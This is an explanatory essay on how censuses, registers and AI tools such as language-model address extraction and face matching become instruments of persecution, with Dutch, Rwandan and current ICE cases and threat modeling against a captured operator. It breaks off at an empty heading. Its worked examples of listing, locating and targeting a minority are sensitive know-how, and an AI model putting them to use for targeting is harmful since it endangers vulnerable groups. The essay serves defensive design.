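# Designing Data and AI Systems That Resist Being Turned to Repression

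## How a record kept for administration becomes a tool of repression

States count residents to share out seats in parliament, register births and addresses, list taxpayers, and keep files on everyone who draws a pension or benefit. A population data system is any census, register or administrative file that records the people of a country or of a defined group. Seltzer and Anderson (2001), in *The Dark Side of Numbers*, also use the term for sample surveys. They warn against treating registers as office routine unconnected to statistics, since in many countries the statistics office set up or modernized the population register.

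Most administrative record-keeping is useful and routine, but some of the same systems have also helped armies and police find people to expel, intern or kill. Seltzer and Anderson list ten documented cases in which officials either misused such a system in a major human rights abuse or tried to extend one when misuse was highly likely. Six are from the Holocaust. The others include the removal of American Indians from their lands, the internment of Japanese Americans, deportations under Stalin and the Rwandan genocide of 1994.

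A system's operator is the body, such as a statistics office or a city's welfare department, that runs it and can change its rules, staff and software. Repurposing means using data or a system for something other than its original purpose, and gradual repurposing is often called function creep. For example, Moscow's metro introduced a face recognition system called Sfera so that riders could pay at the gate. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), a comparison of six AI systems in six countries, reports that by 2022 the police had detained 141 residents over protests after identifying them through Sfera.

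A system is captured when control of it passes to people who want to use it for repression, whether by invasion, coup, election or a change of policy. The standard example is the Dutch population register, completed before the German occupation. Repression in Moscow required no invasion or coup, so a designer has to consider the present operator as well as the next one.

The usual legal safeguard is purpose limitation, which prohibits using data for purposes incompatible with the one it was collected for. *The AI State is a Surveillance State* (Salvaggio, 2025) describes a related US law, the Privacy Act of 1974, as a firewall against agencies sharing records without clear justification and oversight.

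### Five steps from file to arrest

Seltzer and Anderson write that many large abuses depend on statistics and record systems to "define, find, and attack" a target population that starts out dispersed. This involves five steps, each requiring different data: define the group, list its members, find their current addresses, recognize them, and seize them. To illustrate the steps with numbers, this section uses an invented city with a benefits register of 1,000,000 residents. About 20,000 of them belong to a minority that a later government targets.

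Officials first have to define the target group in terms they can match to records. The usual criteria are race, ethnicity, religion, country of birth or ancestry, and mother tongue, and many registers hold at least one of them. But persecutors have sometimes chosen much broader targets, such as city dwellers or people with an advanced education, so a designer cannot be sure in advance which fields are dangerous. A register can also make a category more rigid, as colonial registration in Rwanda did with "Hutu" and "Tutsi".

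To list the minority's members, officials need microdata, meaning records about identifiable individuals, that include both the trait and a name or number. If the example city's register has a field for religion, a single query produces the list. If it doesn't, officials must join the register to another file that records religion (linkage) or estimate religion from names and neighborhoods (proxy inference). Without a list, police who stopped residents at random would have to check 50 people, on average, to find one member of the minority. Lists can also come from records other than a census or population register. Seltzer and Anderson note that in Sri Lanka in 1983, anti-Tamil rioters apparently found their victims' homes and businesses using lists generated from official voting and tax records.

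Addresses on a list go out of date as people move. If a tenth of those in the example city are wrong, a first round of raids misses about 2,000 of the 20,000. Benefits and health files help fill this gap because people who want their payments and letters have a reason to report a move. Today, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has an application for finding current addresses called ELITE, built by the software company Palantir. It maps potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each and gives a confidence score for the person's current address, according to internal ICE material described in 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, a report from January 2026. Some of the addresses come from the federal health department.

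ELITE also uses language models to extract addresses from rap sheets and warrants, which officers used to do slowly by hand, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025). The department, which oversees ICE, classed the tool as not high-impact because it only extracts and tidies address data and officers review the results before they act. That may be a fair account of the software's role in any single decision, but it understates its role in the whole operation, because officers cannot arrest a listed person at home without an address.

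Recognizing people requires something that ties a body to a record, such as a photograph, fingerprint, card or number. On the San Carlos reservation in Arizona, the authorities took a complete census in 1884 and made each man wear a numbered brass tag, with a different shape for each tribe. Seltzer and Anderson quote an officer's memoir that describes a search for deer poachers. An officer called the band together, walked down the line looking only at the tags, and picked out the men he wanted. ICE's Mobile Fortify app, in use since May 2025, is used for the same purpose with faces and fingerprints. According to DHS, the app sends them to government matching systems and displays possible matches with biographical details.

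Detaining people depends mostly on officers, vehicles and places to hold them. The data that helps is about how many people to expect, on which streets and at what time. Some Moscow residents who had joined earlier protests told reporters that police arrested them ahead of big holidays, before anyone had planned a new protest.

The police follow the same five steps to catch a murderer, so a designer can't simply remove the capability. Immigration enforcement is relevant here because it follows the same path from an administrative file to an arrest, and officials are using that path today. It is not equivalent to the abuses on Seltzer and Anderson's list.

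### What gets misused

Seltzer and Anderson distinguish four things that a population data system can supply, of which names and addresses are the most obvious danger. The first is macrodata, statistics for whole countries, provinces or large cities, which serve policy and propaganda but are usually of little help in an operation. The second is mesodata, statistics for areas small enough to guide operations on the ground. A count for one village may be enough, while a large city needs figures by ward or block. The third is microdata, the named records themselves. The fourth is everything else the institution can offer, above all the expertise of its staff.

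Mesodata deserve more suspicion than they usually get. Suppose 10,000 people, half of the example city's minority, live in blocks with 50,000 residents altogether. A table of counts by block, with no names, raises the yield of a door-to-door search from one person in 50 to one in five. A government with enough officers can then cordon off those blocks without a list of names. ELITE seems to support something similar. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* describes a system that favors sending officers to a neighborhood over certainty about any one address.

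Expertise is easy to overlook because almost every protection applies to data. Confidentiality laws usually cover identifiable answers, encryption covers files, and an access log records queries. None of these is triggered when a statistician who knows how the files fit together goes to work for the army, as Calvert Dedrick of the US Census Bureau did in San Francisco in 1942. The officials in such cases were often well regarded in their fields. Seltzer and Anderson judge that ideology, patriotism and fear motivated these officials less than bureaucratic opportunism and professional zeal, though they caution that the cases studied so far may not be representative. If they are right, screening staff for extremists would miss most of the problem. Contractors can also supply expertise. According to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*, Palantir says its employees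 use their access to a customer's data only to help integrate and analyze it. That is a defense against the charge of hoarding data, but a hostile operator would need exactly those skills.

### Five kinds of safeguard

Seltzer and Anderson sort the available protections into five kinds. The table lists their examples, with a final column added to show how a hostile operator could respond.

| Safeguard | Example | A hostile operator's way around it |
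| --- | --- | --- |
| Substantive: do not collect or keep the trait | The Netherlands dropped religion from its census and register soon after the Second World War | Start collecting the trait, or infer it from other fields |
| Methodological and technological: make the data less exact | Survey only a sample, swap answers between records, use only large areas | Go back to the original records, if any survive |
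| Organizational and operational: arrange who holds what | One survey kept the file linking names to answers in a foreign country | Pressure or replace the holders, which is harder across a border |
| Legal: forbid disclosure | Confidentiality laws for census answers | Amend, suspend or ignore the law |
| Ethical: bind the profession | The United Nations' Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics | Dismiss or bypass those who refuse |

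They concede that few of these safeguards are absolute, but argue that each makes misuse more expensive or politically harder. The persecution may still go ahead, but less efficiently, and lives may be saved. This modest standard is probably the right one. It means that a safeguard that delays a list by six months has not failed just because the list is eventually compiled. It also means that somebody has to estimate the delay and weigh it against the loss of useful data, since most of these measures hinder honest work too. Some minority advocates in the United States and the United Kingdom have been among the strongest supporters of recording ethnicity, because programs against discrimination rely on the figures.

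### Whether a safeguard needs the operator's cooperation

The last column of the table points to a difference, across all five kinds, between safeguards that work only while the operator cooperates and those that still bind an operator who does not.

Most everyday data protection depends on the operator's cooperation. A retention limit works only if somebody runs the deletion job, and an access log works only if somebody reads it and cares what it shows. Encrypting the database protects it from a thief but not from the operator, who has the key. In the early 1970s, an advisory committee to the US health department worried less about outside intruders than about preventing "'authorized' access for 'unauthorized' purposes" (quoted in Salvaggio). The committee had in mind employees who took bribes for information or passed it to outsiders as a favor, but an operator that turns hostile can authorize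 any access itself.

Sania and colleagues conclude that operational safeguards are not enough on their own, because they rely on users to comply. Police who search the license plate cameras of the US company Flock Safety must log a purpose, but investigators found entries too vague to audit usefully. Israel's military said that analysts verified each target proposed by Lavender, its system for identifying militants in Gaza. According to investigative reports, each check took 20 seconds, enough to confirm that the target was male. Sania and colleagues also conclude that developers should assume that public systems may be repurposed.

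A safeguard constrains even an operator that wants to ignore it if misusing the data requires something the operator lacks and an order cannot produce. The operator may never have recorded who belongs to a minority, may have destroyed the records before the order came, or may need a decryption key from someone beyond its reach. Designers can test a system by supposing that the head of the agency orders staff to hand over the minority's names and addresses, and that everyone obeys. Any safeguard that would still prevent the handover does not depend on goodwill.

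Privacy engineers make a similar distinction. *The control over personal data* (2015) contrasts soft privacy, in which people lose control of their data and have to trust whoever holds it, with hard privacy, which aims to avoid or at least reduce trust in third parties. A smart electricity meter can be designed for hard privacy, so that the supplier learns each household's quarterly fee and no other personal data. Distributed trust, which *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015) describes, falls between the two. Several entities each hold part of the data, and the protection lasts as long as enough of them refuse to collude. This protection may fail against capture if the entities are ministries of one government, because a prime minister could tell them to collude.

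The difference between the two categories is one of degree. An operator can change its software, so even strong cryptography protects data already collected better than data collected later. Safeguards that need cooperation can still protect people while courts function. The dispute over Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people on low incomes, shows both their value and their limits. In December 2025 a federal judge allowed health officials to give ICE certain details, including home addresses, about immigrants without lawful status in the states that had sued. Officials sent more than that in January, including a dataset on millions of people, some in the country legally. The judge temporarily halted the sharing in late May, NPR reports, but officials later sent the same dataset again by mistake. ICE said it had deleted the file, then found a day later that half a dozen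 users still had a copy of the January version. The court could order the deletion, but it had to rely on ICE to search its own computers.

### What AI changes

For most of the history of registration, the labor of handling records limited their misuse without anyone having to design a safeguard. In *Population Registration in Germany, 1842–1945*, Frohman (2020) argues that storing and sending information on paper limited what officials and police could do with the German registries, although the registries never fully lost their original security function. The American committee of the 1970s feared dossiers compiled from many files, but saw no existing technical structure that could produce them.

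That protection is disappearing. Language models search free text, as ELITE does with warrants, face recognition matches people to records, and software monitors camera feeds continuously. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, warns that AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and at massive scale. Amodei heads Anthropic, which sells such models and was then in dispute with the department over surveillance. Sania and colleagues, who have no product to sell, also describe a dramatic fall in the cost and labor of surveillance. They add that repression does not depend on very capable AI. In Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the state has detained Uyghurs en masse, the police platform gathers data with advanced computer vision, but investigators found that people were selected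 for detention by simple rules.

Suppose the example city's register has no field for minority membership, but caseworkers' notes often reveal it. At five minutes a file, reading 1,000,000 files takes about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 42 clerks. A language model can read the files without the clerks. Clerks can work slowly, lose files, warn a neighbor or refuse outright. Ethical safeguards depend on people having these chances to resist, and automation removes most of them.

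## How much population registers contributed to persecution

Historians who argue that good records made the Holocaust deadlier often cite the Netherlands. The country had an unusually thorough population register when Germany invaded in May 1940, and about 73% of its Jews died, the highest share in occupied western Europe. These two facts alone don't show that one caused the other. Designers need to know how much the register contributed to the deaths, because leaving information out of a register, or making it slower to use, makes ordinary administration harder.

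### From personal cards to deportation lists

Dutch municipalities had kept population registers under common rules since 1850. They started with bound address books, moved to loose cards for each family, and in 1938 switched to a personal card for every resident. Residents had to report a new address or a change in marital status, and a national inspectorate supervised the local offices. Two senior officials, H. W. Methorst and Jacob Lentz, had explained the thinking behind such registers to German readers in *The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands* (1936). They called a population register "a collection of paper people" who stood in for the real ones and gave the authorities whatever information they wanted. Their aims were peaceful. Methorst, who ran the statistics office, expected simpler municipal administration and better social research.

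By July 1940 the occupation government wanted a list of all Jews by name. Tammes (2009), in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden*, used the inspectorate's correspondence with mayors to reconstruct what followed. The Germans first planned to extract a separate file of Jews from the existing registers, which would have required no cooperation from the Jews. Lentz, the head of the inspectorate, objected that the cards showed only whether someone belonged to the Portuguese or the Dutch Jewish congregation. The Germans defined Jews by their grandparents, and tracing everyone's ancestry through older registers would take years. Lentz also warned that the security police lacked the expertise to keep such a file in order, and the Germans dropped the plan.

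A decree of January 1941 ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to report to the mayor and fill in a form of 20 questions. A person was classed as a "full" Jew if they had at least three Jewish grandparents, or if they had two and either had a Jewish spouse or belonged to a Jewish congregation. Municipal staff compared each form with the person's personal card.

Almost everyone obeyed the order to register. Many people assumed that the authorities could easily find the information anyway, in government files or the congregation's records, and that their neighbors and colleagues already knew. Tammes (2017), in *Surviving the Holocaust*, adds that Jews in early 1941 could hardly have foreseen what was coming, and that municipal registers commonly recorded religion. So the religion field made refusal look pointless, even though it did not fit the German definition of a Jew. It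 also helped officials check who had failed to report. In March 1942 Lentz asked mayors to search for these people, starting with cards that showed membership of a Jewish congregation, Jewish-sounding names, and relatives of people already registered. Tammes could not establish how many mayors carried out this laborious order.

The officials were quick and thorough. By late March 1941 three-quarters of the municipalities with Jewish residents had sent in their forms, and by 2 May Amsterdam had sent 85,516. Lentz's office checked the forms against a list of eleven possible defects and sent comments to 324 of the 526 municipalities, most often because the mayor had forgotten to initial a date. It told 83 of them to supply or correct the racial classification on one or more forms, and all 83 did so promptly. Tammes found no municipality that sabotaged the registration.

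Lentz rented a Hollerith machine, which sorted and counted punched cards, to process the results. The count for 1 October 1941 was 140,001 "full" Jews and 20,885 people in the "half" and "quarter" categories. The operation had taken about nine months, whereas Lentz had predicted that searching the old registers would take years.

According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims*, the Germans and their collaborators found people through paper records and local knowledge, while the government could use census machines to learn how many Jews lived in a given city. Popular accounts tend to exaggerate the machines' role. In the Netherlands, the important paper record was the personal card. Clerks marked the cards of Jews with a "J" and attached a clip to the top so that anyone could spot them in a drawer. The cards also stayed current. Anne Frank House's *All Jews need to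 register* quotes Friedrich Wimmer, the SS officer in charge, who valued the close link with the population register because it would quickly show any change, such as a move.

Lentz also designed an identity card, compulsory from April 1941 for everyone aged 15 or over. It had a photograph, a fingerprint and a unique number, and the authorities later stamped a large "J" on the cards of Jews. Special ink and watermarked paper made the card hard to forge, but the number was probably the greater obstacle. Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory* explains that an ordinary policeman could expose an almost perfect forgery by checking its number against the register. To make a false card safe, forgers therefore needed a civil servant willing to enter a nonexistent person in the central files.

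By 1942 the addresses on the registration forms were a year old. Between February and June the occupiers asked mayors, province by province, for fresh lists of Jewish residents. Most requests specified an alphabetical list in German with exact addresses, in five copies, for the Central Office for Jewish Emigration, which organized the deportations. The deadline was 15 July 1942, the day the first deportation train left the transit camp at Westerbork. Most Jews received a summons at their registered address, or police came there to fetch them. The Germans deported 107,000 people from the Netherlands and murdered about 102,000 of them, according to the German educational site Lernen aus der Geschichte.

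### The case that registration was decisive

Seltzer and Anderson argue that the registers and identity cards played an important role in these arrests. They compare the Dutch death rate of 73% with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. Within the Netherlands, Jewish refugees from Germany and other countries died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and they think the best explanation is that the refugees avoided registration. Wimmer stressed the importance of the system in September 1941, though he was describing a program that he ran. The historians David Luebke and Sybil Milton, whose work Tammes set out to test, went further and considered registration a necessary condition for roundups and deportation.

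The national comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because Belgium and France registered Jews too. All Belgian municipalities helped build a separate card file of Jews. Brussels hired twenty extra clerks for it and Antwerp forty, and Antwerp's staff updated the cards daily from the population register. France had last counted its population by religion in 1872, so the authorities there also made Jews report themselves. The French form asked only married people for an address, and the files outside Paris had many gaps and errors, but a police department constantly updated the file for Paris and its surroundings. Tammes doubts that the defects in the French files can explain much of the difference in survival.

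The three Jewish communities also differed. About 85% of the Jews in the Netherlands came from families who had been fully integrated citizens for generations, according to *General Introduction Part II* by EHRI, a European network of Holocaust archives. In Belgium, more than 90% were immigrants or refugees. This difference could have affected how much people trusted official orders, but it isn't obvious in which direction. Immigrants in Amsterdam survived more often than natives, while deportations in Antwerp and Paris hit immigrants hardest.

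The argument about refugees also has a problem, because many of them did register. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum puts the number of refugees from the German Reich who registered in the Netherlands at some 25,000. Tammes's later study also allows a direct check. He traced the fates of 77,238 Jews on a surviving Amsterdam registration list, of whom about 75% died, and compared people who were alike in age, occupation, religion and other recorded characteristics. The odds of survival were 1.59 times as high for those born abroad. For a typical group in his model, that means 34% of the foreign-born survived, compared with 24% of the Dutch-born.

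Everyone in this comparison had registered, so avoiding the list cannot explain the difference. Tammes suggests that immigrants may have understood Nazi intentions sooner and tried harder to hide or flee. German Jews also had more access to temporary exemptions through a refugee committee that had become part of the Jewish Council. They also held posts in Westerbork that let them postpone deportation. Some refugees may still have saved themselves by never registering, and they would not appear in a study of the list. Even so, Seltzer and Anderson's explanation cannot account for as much as they claimed.

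Belgium offers better evidence that the quality of records matters. In Antwerp 65% of the Jews died, against 37% in Brussels, 42% in Charleroi and 35% in Liège. The historian Lieven Saerens attributes the difference partly to Antwerp's earlier registration of foreign Jews and its more careful record of who had collected a yellow star. Other historians point to the Antwerp police, who were less reluctant than the Brussels police to help with arrests. Both explanations may be correct, since careful records are most dangerous when the police are willing to use them.

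### Tammes's test

In his 2009 article, Tammes turned the argument into two hypotheses. If registration was necessary, few Jews should have died in places that did not register them. If it was only a useful tool, the death rate should still have been higher in places with registration than in places without. He sorted 21 countries or areas that Germany occupied or that collaborated with it into three groups. Group 1 had registered its Jews before deporting or killing them, group 2 had done so only partly or afterwards, and group 3 had not done so at all. He then fitted a straight line to the death rates:

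*percentage of Jews killed = 48.8 + 10.6 × group number*

The line predicts that about 59% died in areas with full prior registration, 70% where it was partial or late, and 81% where there was none. The predicted death rate rises as registration falls, the opposite of what the second hypothesis implies. The p-value was 0.196, so if registration and death rates were unrelated, chance alone would produce a slope at least this steep about one time in five. By the usual standard, this is not a significant effect in either direction.

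The individual areas are more informative than the line. The table lists some of them, with death rates from Tammes and from Seltzer and Anderson.

| Area | Registration before deportation or killing | Share of Jews who died | What helped or hindered the persecutors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | Yes | 73% | Current addresses, cooperative municipalities |
| Belgium | Yes | 40% | Police cooperation varied by city |
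| France | Yes, less accurate outside Paris | 25% | Paris police kept a current file |
| Bulgaria | Yes | 18% | Planned deportations from Sofia never took place |
| Kavala, in Bulgarian-occupied Greece | Yes | 92% | Bulgaria agreed to deport Jews from the new territories |
| Denmark | No | Under 10% | The plan leaked, and Sweden was close |
| Latvia | Partial, or after the first massacres | 95% | Local nationalists and police identified victims |

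The Bulgarian state registered Jews in both Bulgaria and Kavala, but the outcomes were very different because of a political decision about whom to deport.

Denmark is the best example for the view that missing records save lives. The Germans had no list when they decided to deport the country's 8,000 Jews in 1943. On 31 August three men stole papers of the Jewish congregation from its chairman's law office. German soldiers raided the community's offices in September but found little, since its leaders had already moved the records to archives. The plan then leaked. Rabbi Marcus Melchior warned people in the synagogue and told them to spread the news, which was easy because nearly all of Denmark's Jews lived in Copenhagen. Resistance groups took about 7,200 people to Sweden by boat. The lack of a list probably gave Jews more time to escape, but the rescue also depended on the warning, the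 boats and a neutral country across the water.

In the Baltic states, the lack of a list protected hardly any Jews. German forces took Riga, Latvia, on 1 July 1941. By October they and their helpers had shot 6,378 Jews in the Bikernieki forest, and Tammes thinks that Latvian nationalists and local policemen told them whom to seize. The authorities did not register Riga's Jews until September, when they did so to put them in a ghetto. In Vilnius, Lithuania, the authorities demanded a list from the Jewish Council in August but never got one. They forced the Jews into a ghetto anyway and estimated their number from ration cards.

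Persecution was possible without registration. Roughly three-quarters of the Holocaust's Jewish victims came from Poland, the Baltic states and the Soviet Union, the US Holocaust Memorial Museum notes, and many lived in mostly Jewish communities that were easy to find. In Kavala, where Jews were registered, a survivor thought registration unnecessary because everyone knew who was Jewish.

Lists could also fail if people had warning of a raid. In October 1943 the SS officer Theodor Dannecker went to Rome with a membership list stolen from the Jewish community, another list from the Interior Ministry, and a map. Rumors of the raid had circulated for days, and many people had already left or gone into hiding. Tammes distinguishes between making people visible in a file and making them findable, and Dannecker had achieved only the first.

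Tammes considers his comparison of Dutch municipalities the stronger test of the hypothesis that registration was a useful tool. He looked at 122 municipalities with at least 25 "full" Jewish residents. All had complied with the decree and used the same card system, yet the share of these residents who survived ranged from roughly a tenth to more than three-quarters. Zeeland, where officials had started drawing up lists in June 1940, before anyone ordered them to, had the highest survival rate of any province. He concludes that other factors must have affected survival.

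### Why the test leaves room for a real effect

The municipal comparison is the weaker of the two for measuring how much registration contributed. It shows that something other than registration made a large difference from town to town, but it can't measure the effect of registration because every town had a register. If the Dutch system had raised the death rate by 20 percentage points everywhere, the spread between the towns would look much the same.

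The comparison of countries includes places without registration, but it covers only 21 areas, and only four of them had none. The published slope and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6 to +27 percentage points in the death rate for each step from full registration toward none. Because there are two steps, the data are compatible with registration having added about 12 points to the death rate, which among 140,000 people would be nearly 17,000 deaths. The effect is not statistically significant, but this does not show that registration had no effect.

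Adding more countries to the comparison would not solve another problem, which is that the Germans tended to register people where they needed lists. In northwestern Europe they proceeded cautiously and registered Jews before taking harsher measures, and they deported people by train to distant camps. In the occupied Soviet territories, mobile killing units shot people near their homes, often with local help. Tammes himself notes that most of the countries without full registration were more strongly antisemitic.

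Comparing death rates in places with and without registration can be badly misleading. In a hypothetical hostile region, for example, 90% of the targeted people would die with or without a list. In a less hostile region, 30% would die without a list and 50% with one. If the persecutors made a list only in the less hostile region, the death rate would be 50% with registration and 90% without it, even though the list raised the death rate in that region by 20 percentage points.

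The three groups are also too coarse to guide a designer. They put France, whose records were missing addresses, together with the Netherlands, whose registration cards followed people whenever they moved. Tammes tested whether drawing up a list of Jews was associated with more deaths. His grouping does not measure register quality, so it cannot show whether a good general population register makes such a list deadlier.

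Tammes's own article contains evidence that registration led to deaths. Jews married to non-Jews could get an exemption from deportation. Lentz's inspectorate counted 18,886 people who appeared to qualify on the 1941 forms, but judged the figure unreliable. The authorities made them declare their marriages again in September 1942, and only about 9,500 had done so by the end of November. Some of the original answers were wrong because people had misunderstood the questions. But Tammes thinks that without the registration and the counts, the authorities might never have noticed the problem, and thousands more Jews might have been eligible for exemption.

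### Later studies of individual people

Historians have since moved from comparing countries to following individuals. The most relevant study is Nicolas Mariot and Claire Zalc's book about Lens, a mining town in northern France. The authorities there first tried to list Jews by reputation, which produced 203 names for the surrounding district in December 1940. The list grew to 482 after they ordered Jews to declare themselves, according to *The 993rd Man* (Jablonka 2012), a review of the book. As in the Netherlands, officials relied on Jews to identify themselves for much of the list.

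Mercklé and Zalc (2018), in *Peut-on modéliser la persécution*, extended that work by reconstructing the wartime lives of 992 Jews from Lens, using about fifteen sets of archives. Of the 992, 460 had declared themselves as Jews. The Germans and their collaborators deported 468 of the 992 and killed 449. The study estimated how each person's choices and characteristics affected the odds of arrest, holding the others constant. The odds for people who had declared themselves were statistically indistinguishable from the odds for those who had not (odds ratio 0.90, where 1 means no difference). The odds were far lower for people who had left Lens (odds ratio 0.02). Raids on 11 and 25 September 1942 took all but about ten of the Jews still in town, while police arrested 218 of the 610 who had left elsewhere in France.

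The comparison between people in Lens who registered and those who did not is the closest thing to a direct test of how much registration contributed to persecution. It suggests that one person's refusal to register gave little protection where the authorities had other ways of finding people. Neighbors denounced Jews, sometimes to get their shops, and the police accepted neighborhood inquiries as proof of who was Jewish.

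The list may still have helped the police. A declaration by one member of a family could lead them to everyone at that address, including those who had declared nothing. Mercklé and Zalc also warn that leaving could be a cause of what happened to a person or a response to it. If fear of being on the list led some people to flee, the figure for leaving includes part of the list's effect. As with the Dutch municipalities, nobody can observe what the September raids would have achieved in Lens without the list.

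Everyone in Tammes's Amsterdam data was on the list, but their odds of survival varied widely. Having a non-Jewish spouse multiplied the odds of surviving by more than five, while unskilled workers had less than half the odds of people without a job. Money and non-Jewish contacts may have helped people hide. Some differences also followed official categories, especially the exemption for mixed marriages. In Lens, the odds of arrest were nearly five times as high for Poles as for French citizens. Once a register identifies a target group, persecutors can use its other fields to choose whom to take first and whom to spare for a time.

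Grosjean, Becker and colleagues are now studying that sorting on a much larger scale in *Jewish deportation in wartime France* (2026), which matches Vichy's registry of Jews to records of 78,930 people whom the authorities imprisoned and deported. Men, city dwellers, foreigners and people living near internment camps were deported earlier, while French citizens and skilled workers were deported later. These results cover only the order of deportation, so they do not measure how many people would have escaped without the registry.

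### Rwanda

Rwanda's registration system outlasted several reversals of policy. In the 1930s, the Belgian colonial administration used it to fix who counted as Hutu and who as Tutsi, mainly to support its policy of favoring Tutsis. The Belgians switched their support to the Hutus in 1959 but kept the registers and identity cards. After independence in 1962, governments that favored Hutus kept them too, and the organizers of the genocide later used the ethnic field they contained.

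The system was still running throughout the country in April 1994. Seltzer and Anderson describe how it worked. Each commune, the local unit of government, kept its own register. Every month it sent the prefecture and the capital, Kigali, a count of residents by ethnicity and lists of individual births, deaths, marriages and moves. Once a year it sent a list of the whole population. All of these recorded ethnicity. The government therefore had both mesodata, showing how many Tutsis lived in each small area, and microdata, giving their names, so it did not need a special census or a decree ordering people to report themselves.

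At roadblocks in Rwanda in 1994, soldiers and militiamen demanded people's identity cards and killed those whose cards identified them as Tutsi. Travelers were strangers to the people at the barrier, who may not have been able to tell Hutu from Tutsi by sight but could check a card in seconds. In victims' home villages, the killers could often rely on what neighbors already knew.

It is much less clear how many deaths depended on the records. Seltzer and Anderson are confident that the killers used information from the registers to plan and carry out the massacres, but they wrote in 2001 that the registers' role had "yet to be spelled out in detail". They don't estimate how many victims the killers would have missed without the registers or cards. The cards probably mattered most for people in flight, who had the best chance of getting away from neighbors who knew them.

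### When a register matters most

These cases suggest that a register adds most when persecutors do not know their victims. This happens when the target group lives scattered among the rest of the population, looks and speaks like them, and has neighbors who cannot or will not identify its members. The Netherlands came close to these conditions, as did Rwandan roadblocks. Where the group lives apart or neighbors are eager to help the persecutors, as in much of eastern Europe, leaving group membership out of the register may protect very few people. Designers should therefore ask what local police and residents already know before relying on such an omission.

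The Dutch sequence also shows that a register can be dangerous even if it doesn't record the trait persecutors are looking for. Lentz's cards did not record grandparents, and the occupiers got around that in nine months by making people report themselves. They could then use the register to check the answers and keep the addresses current. Suppose the example city's register has no field for the minority, the new government orders members to report, and 19,000 of the 20,000 obey. A year later, a tenth of them, 1,900 people, have moved. If the benefits office holds current addresses for every resident, matching on name and date of birth finds most of those people again. Keeping the police away from the address updates might prevent this, but leaving out the sensitive field would not.

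Exner and Schimany, two historians of statistics whom Tammes cites, also doubt that officials drew up the transport lists of early 1941 from the 1939 German census in annexed Austria, because the addresses were out of date and nobody had yet transferred them to a card file. But they accept that summary tables from the census helped officials plan the transports. Counts made from individual records may stay useful for months or years after the records themselves have become of little use for finding a particular person.

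Removing a field can still help indirectly. Dutch Jews registered partly because they believed the state could find them anyway, and the religion entry on their cards made that belief reasonable. Without that entry, as in the postwar Dutch registers, a person who doesn't come forward has a better chance of going unnoticed, and officials have one fewer way to check. This protection is limited because surnames, relatives and congregation records may still identify them.

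The value of a delay depends on what people can do with it. In Denmark and in Rome, a few days' warning let many people go into hiding. In the Netherlands, nearly 18 months passed between the registration decree and the first deportation train from Westerbork, but for most of that time few people knew what the registration was for.

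## Writing down who might misuse the system and what they would need

Dutch municipalities used the same kind of personal card in 1942 as in 1939, but different people were giving the orders. Designers can prepare for such a change by writing a threat model, which lists who might misuse a system, what they would want from it, what powers they would have, and which data and staff they would need. Security engineers routinely write threat models, but they usually don't list their own employer as a possible misuser.

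### When the adversary will own the system

An ordinary security analysis treats everyone outside the operator's organization as a possible attacker. It also covers employees who exceed their authority.

Some of the usual measures become harmful if the adversary is the future operator. A city that keeps copies of its register at three sites can recover from a fire, but it will struggle to destroy the register quickly. A detailed log of visits to city offices helps catch fraud but also gives the next government a record of who went where.

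Even careful work on privacy sometimes assumes a trusted operator. In *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems*, Woodruff, Drewry and colleagues (2025) studied 37 real and fictional products and drew up 22 risk factors for reviewers to check. The framework, written at Google, rates showing an ID only to government verifiers, such as US airport security, as lower risk than showing it to restaurants and gyms. It also rates a government-built ID app as lower risk than a third party's. Both ratings make sense if the worry is data spreading among businesses. Woodruff and colleagues do mention greater government access to data as a possible harm, and they warn about iris databases of refugees. But a reviewer who follows these two ratings will steer data toward the government, which could later use it to arrest people. One remedy is to review the factors a second time, treating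 every trusted party as hostile.

Planning for capture is reasonable even in a stable democracy, because registers last a long time. Nobody can estimate the yearly chance of capture well, but if it were only 1%, the chance over 30 years would be about 26%.

### The example city's register

The example city's benefits register has a record for each of the 1,000,000 residents. Each record holds a resident number, name, date and place of birth, current and past addresses, phone number, household members, bank account, benefits claimed, preferred language for letters, and caseworkers' notes. No field records religion or ethnicity, so the register does not directly identify the 20,000 members of the minority.

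All 800,000 residents aged 16 or over have each supplied a photograph for a benefits card. From each photograph, software has computed a biometric template, a string of numbers used for matching. A camera at the counter compares visitors with their templates.

About 600 caseworkers can open any record, one at a time. Ten database administrators can search the whole register and export the results. The software supplier installs updates remotely, and every night the city sends address changes to the national health service. The city keeps two logs, each for two years. The search log shows which employee opened which record and why, and the visit log shows which resident presented a card, where and when.

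### Applying LINDDUN, and what to add

LINDDUN, a method developed at KU Leuven in Belgium, helps software teams look for privacy problems systematically. The team first draws a diagram of the system's users, processes and data stores, and the data flows between them. It then checks each part of the diagram against seven kinds of threat, whose initials make up the name: linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and non-compliance. Finally, the team ranks the threats and chooses countermeasures.

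In the card check at the city's counters, the resident number links separate visits into a record of someone's movements, and the template can identify a person who hasn't given a name. Non-repudiation, though useful in banking, here means that a resident can't plausibly deny having been at the office beside the main square on the day of a demonstration. Detecting means learning something from the mere existence of a record, for example that a visitor isn't registered in the city. Keeping records of visits for two years counts as excessive data disclosure, since the check takes only seconds. Most residents probably don't know about the log. If nobody runs the deletion job, the city breaches its own policy.

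An honest city would put up a notice, tighten access rights and make sure the deletion job runs, but a hostile operator could undo all of that in a day.

LINDDUN is a better starting point than a method built around intruders because it covers possible harm from an organization's own processing. To analyze the risk of capture, the analyst has to state explicitly that the operator can order staff to do anything, seize any machine and rewrite any program. The diagram should include the staff, their expertise and any files a future government would already hold elsewhere, since a field that looks harmless may match one of those files. The analysis has to cover counts by block as well as individual records. LINDDUN's non-compliance category also needs rethinking, because a government can change the law to make its misuse of the system legal.

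The city's two remaining options are to stop keeping the visit log or to delete entries so soon that little is left on the day of capture.

### Routes to capture

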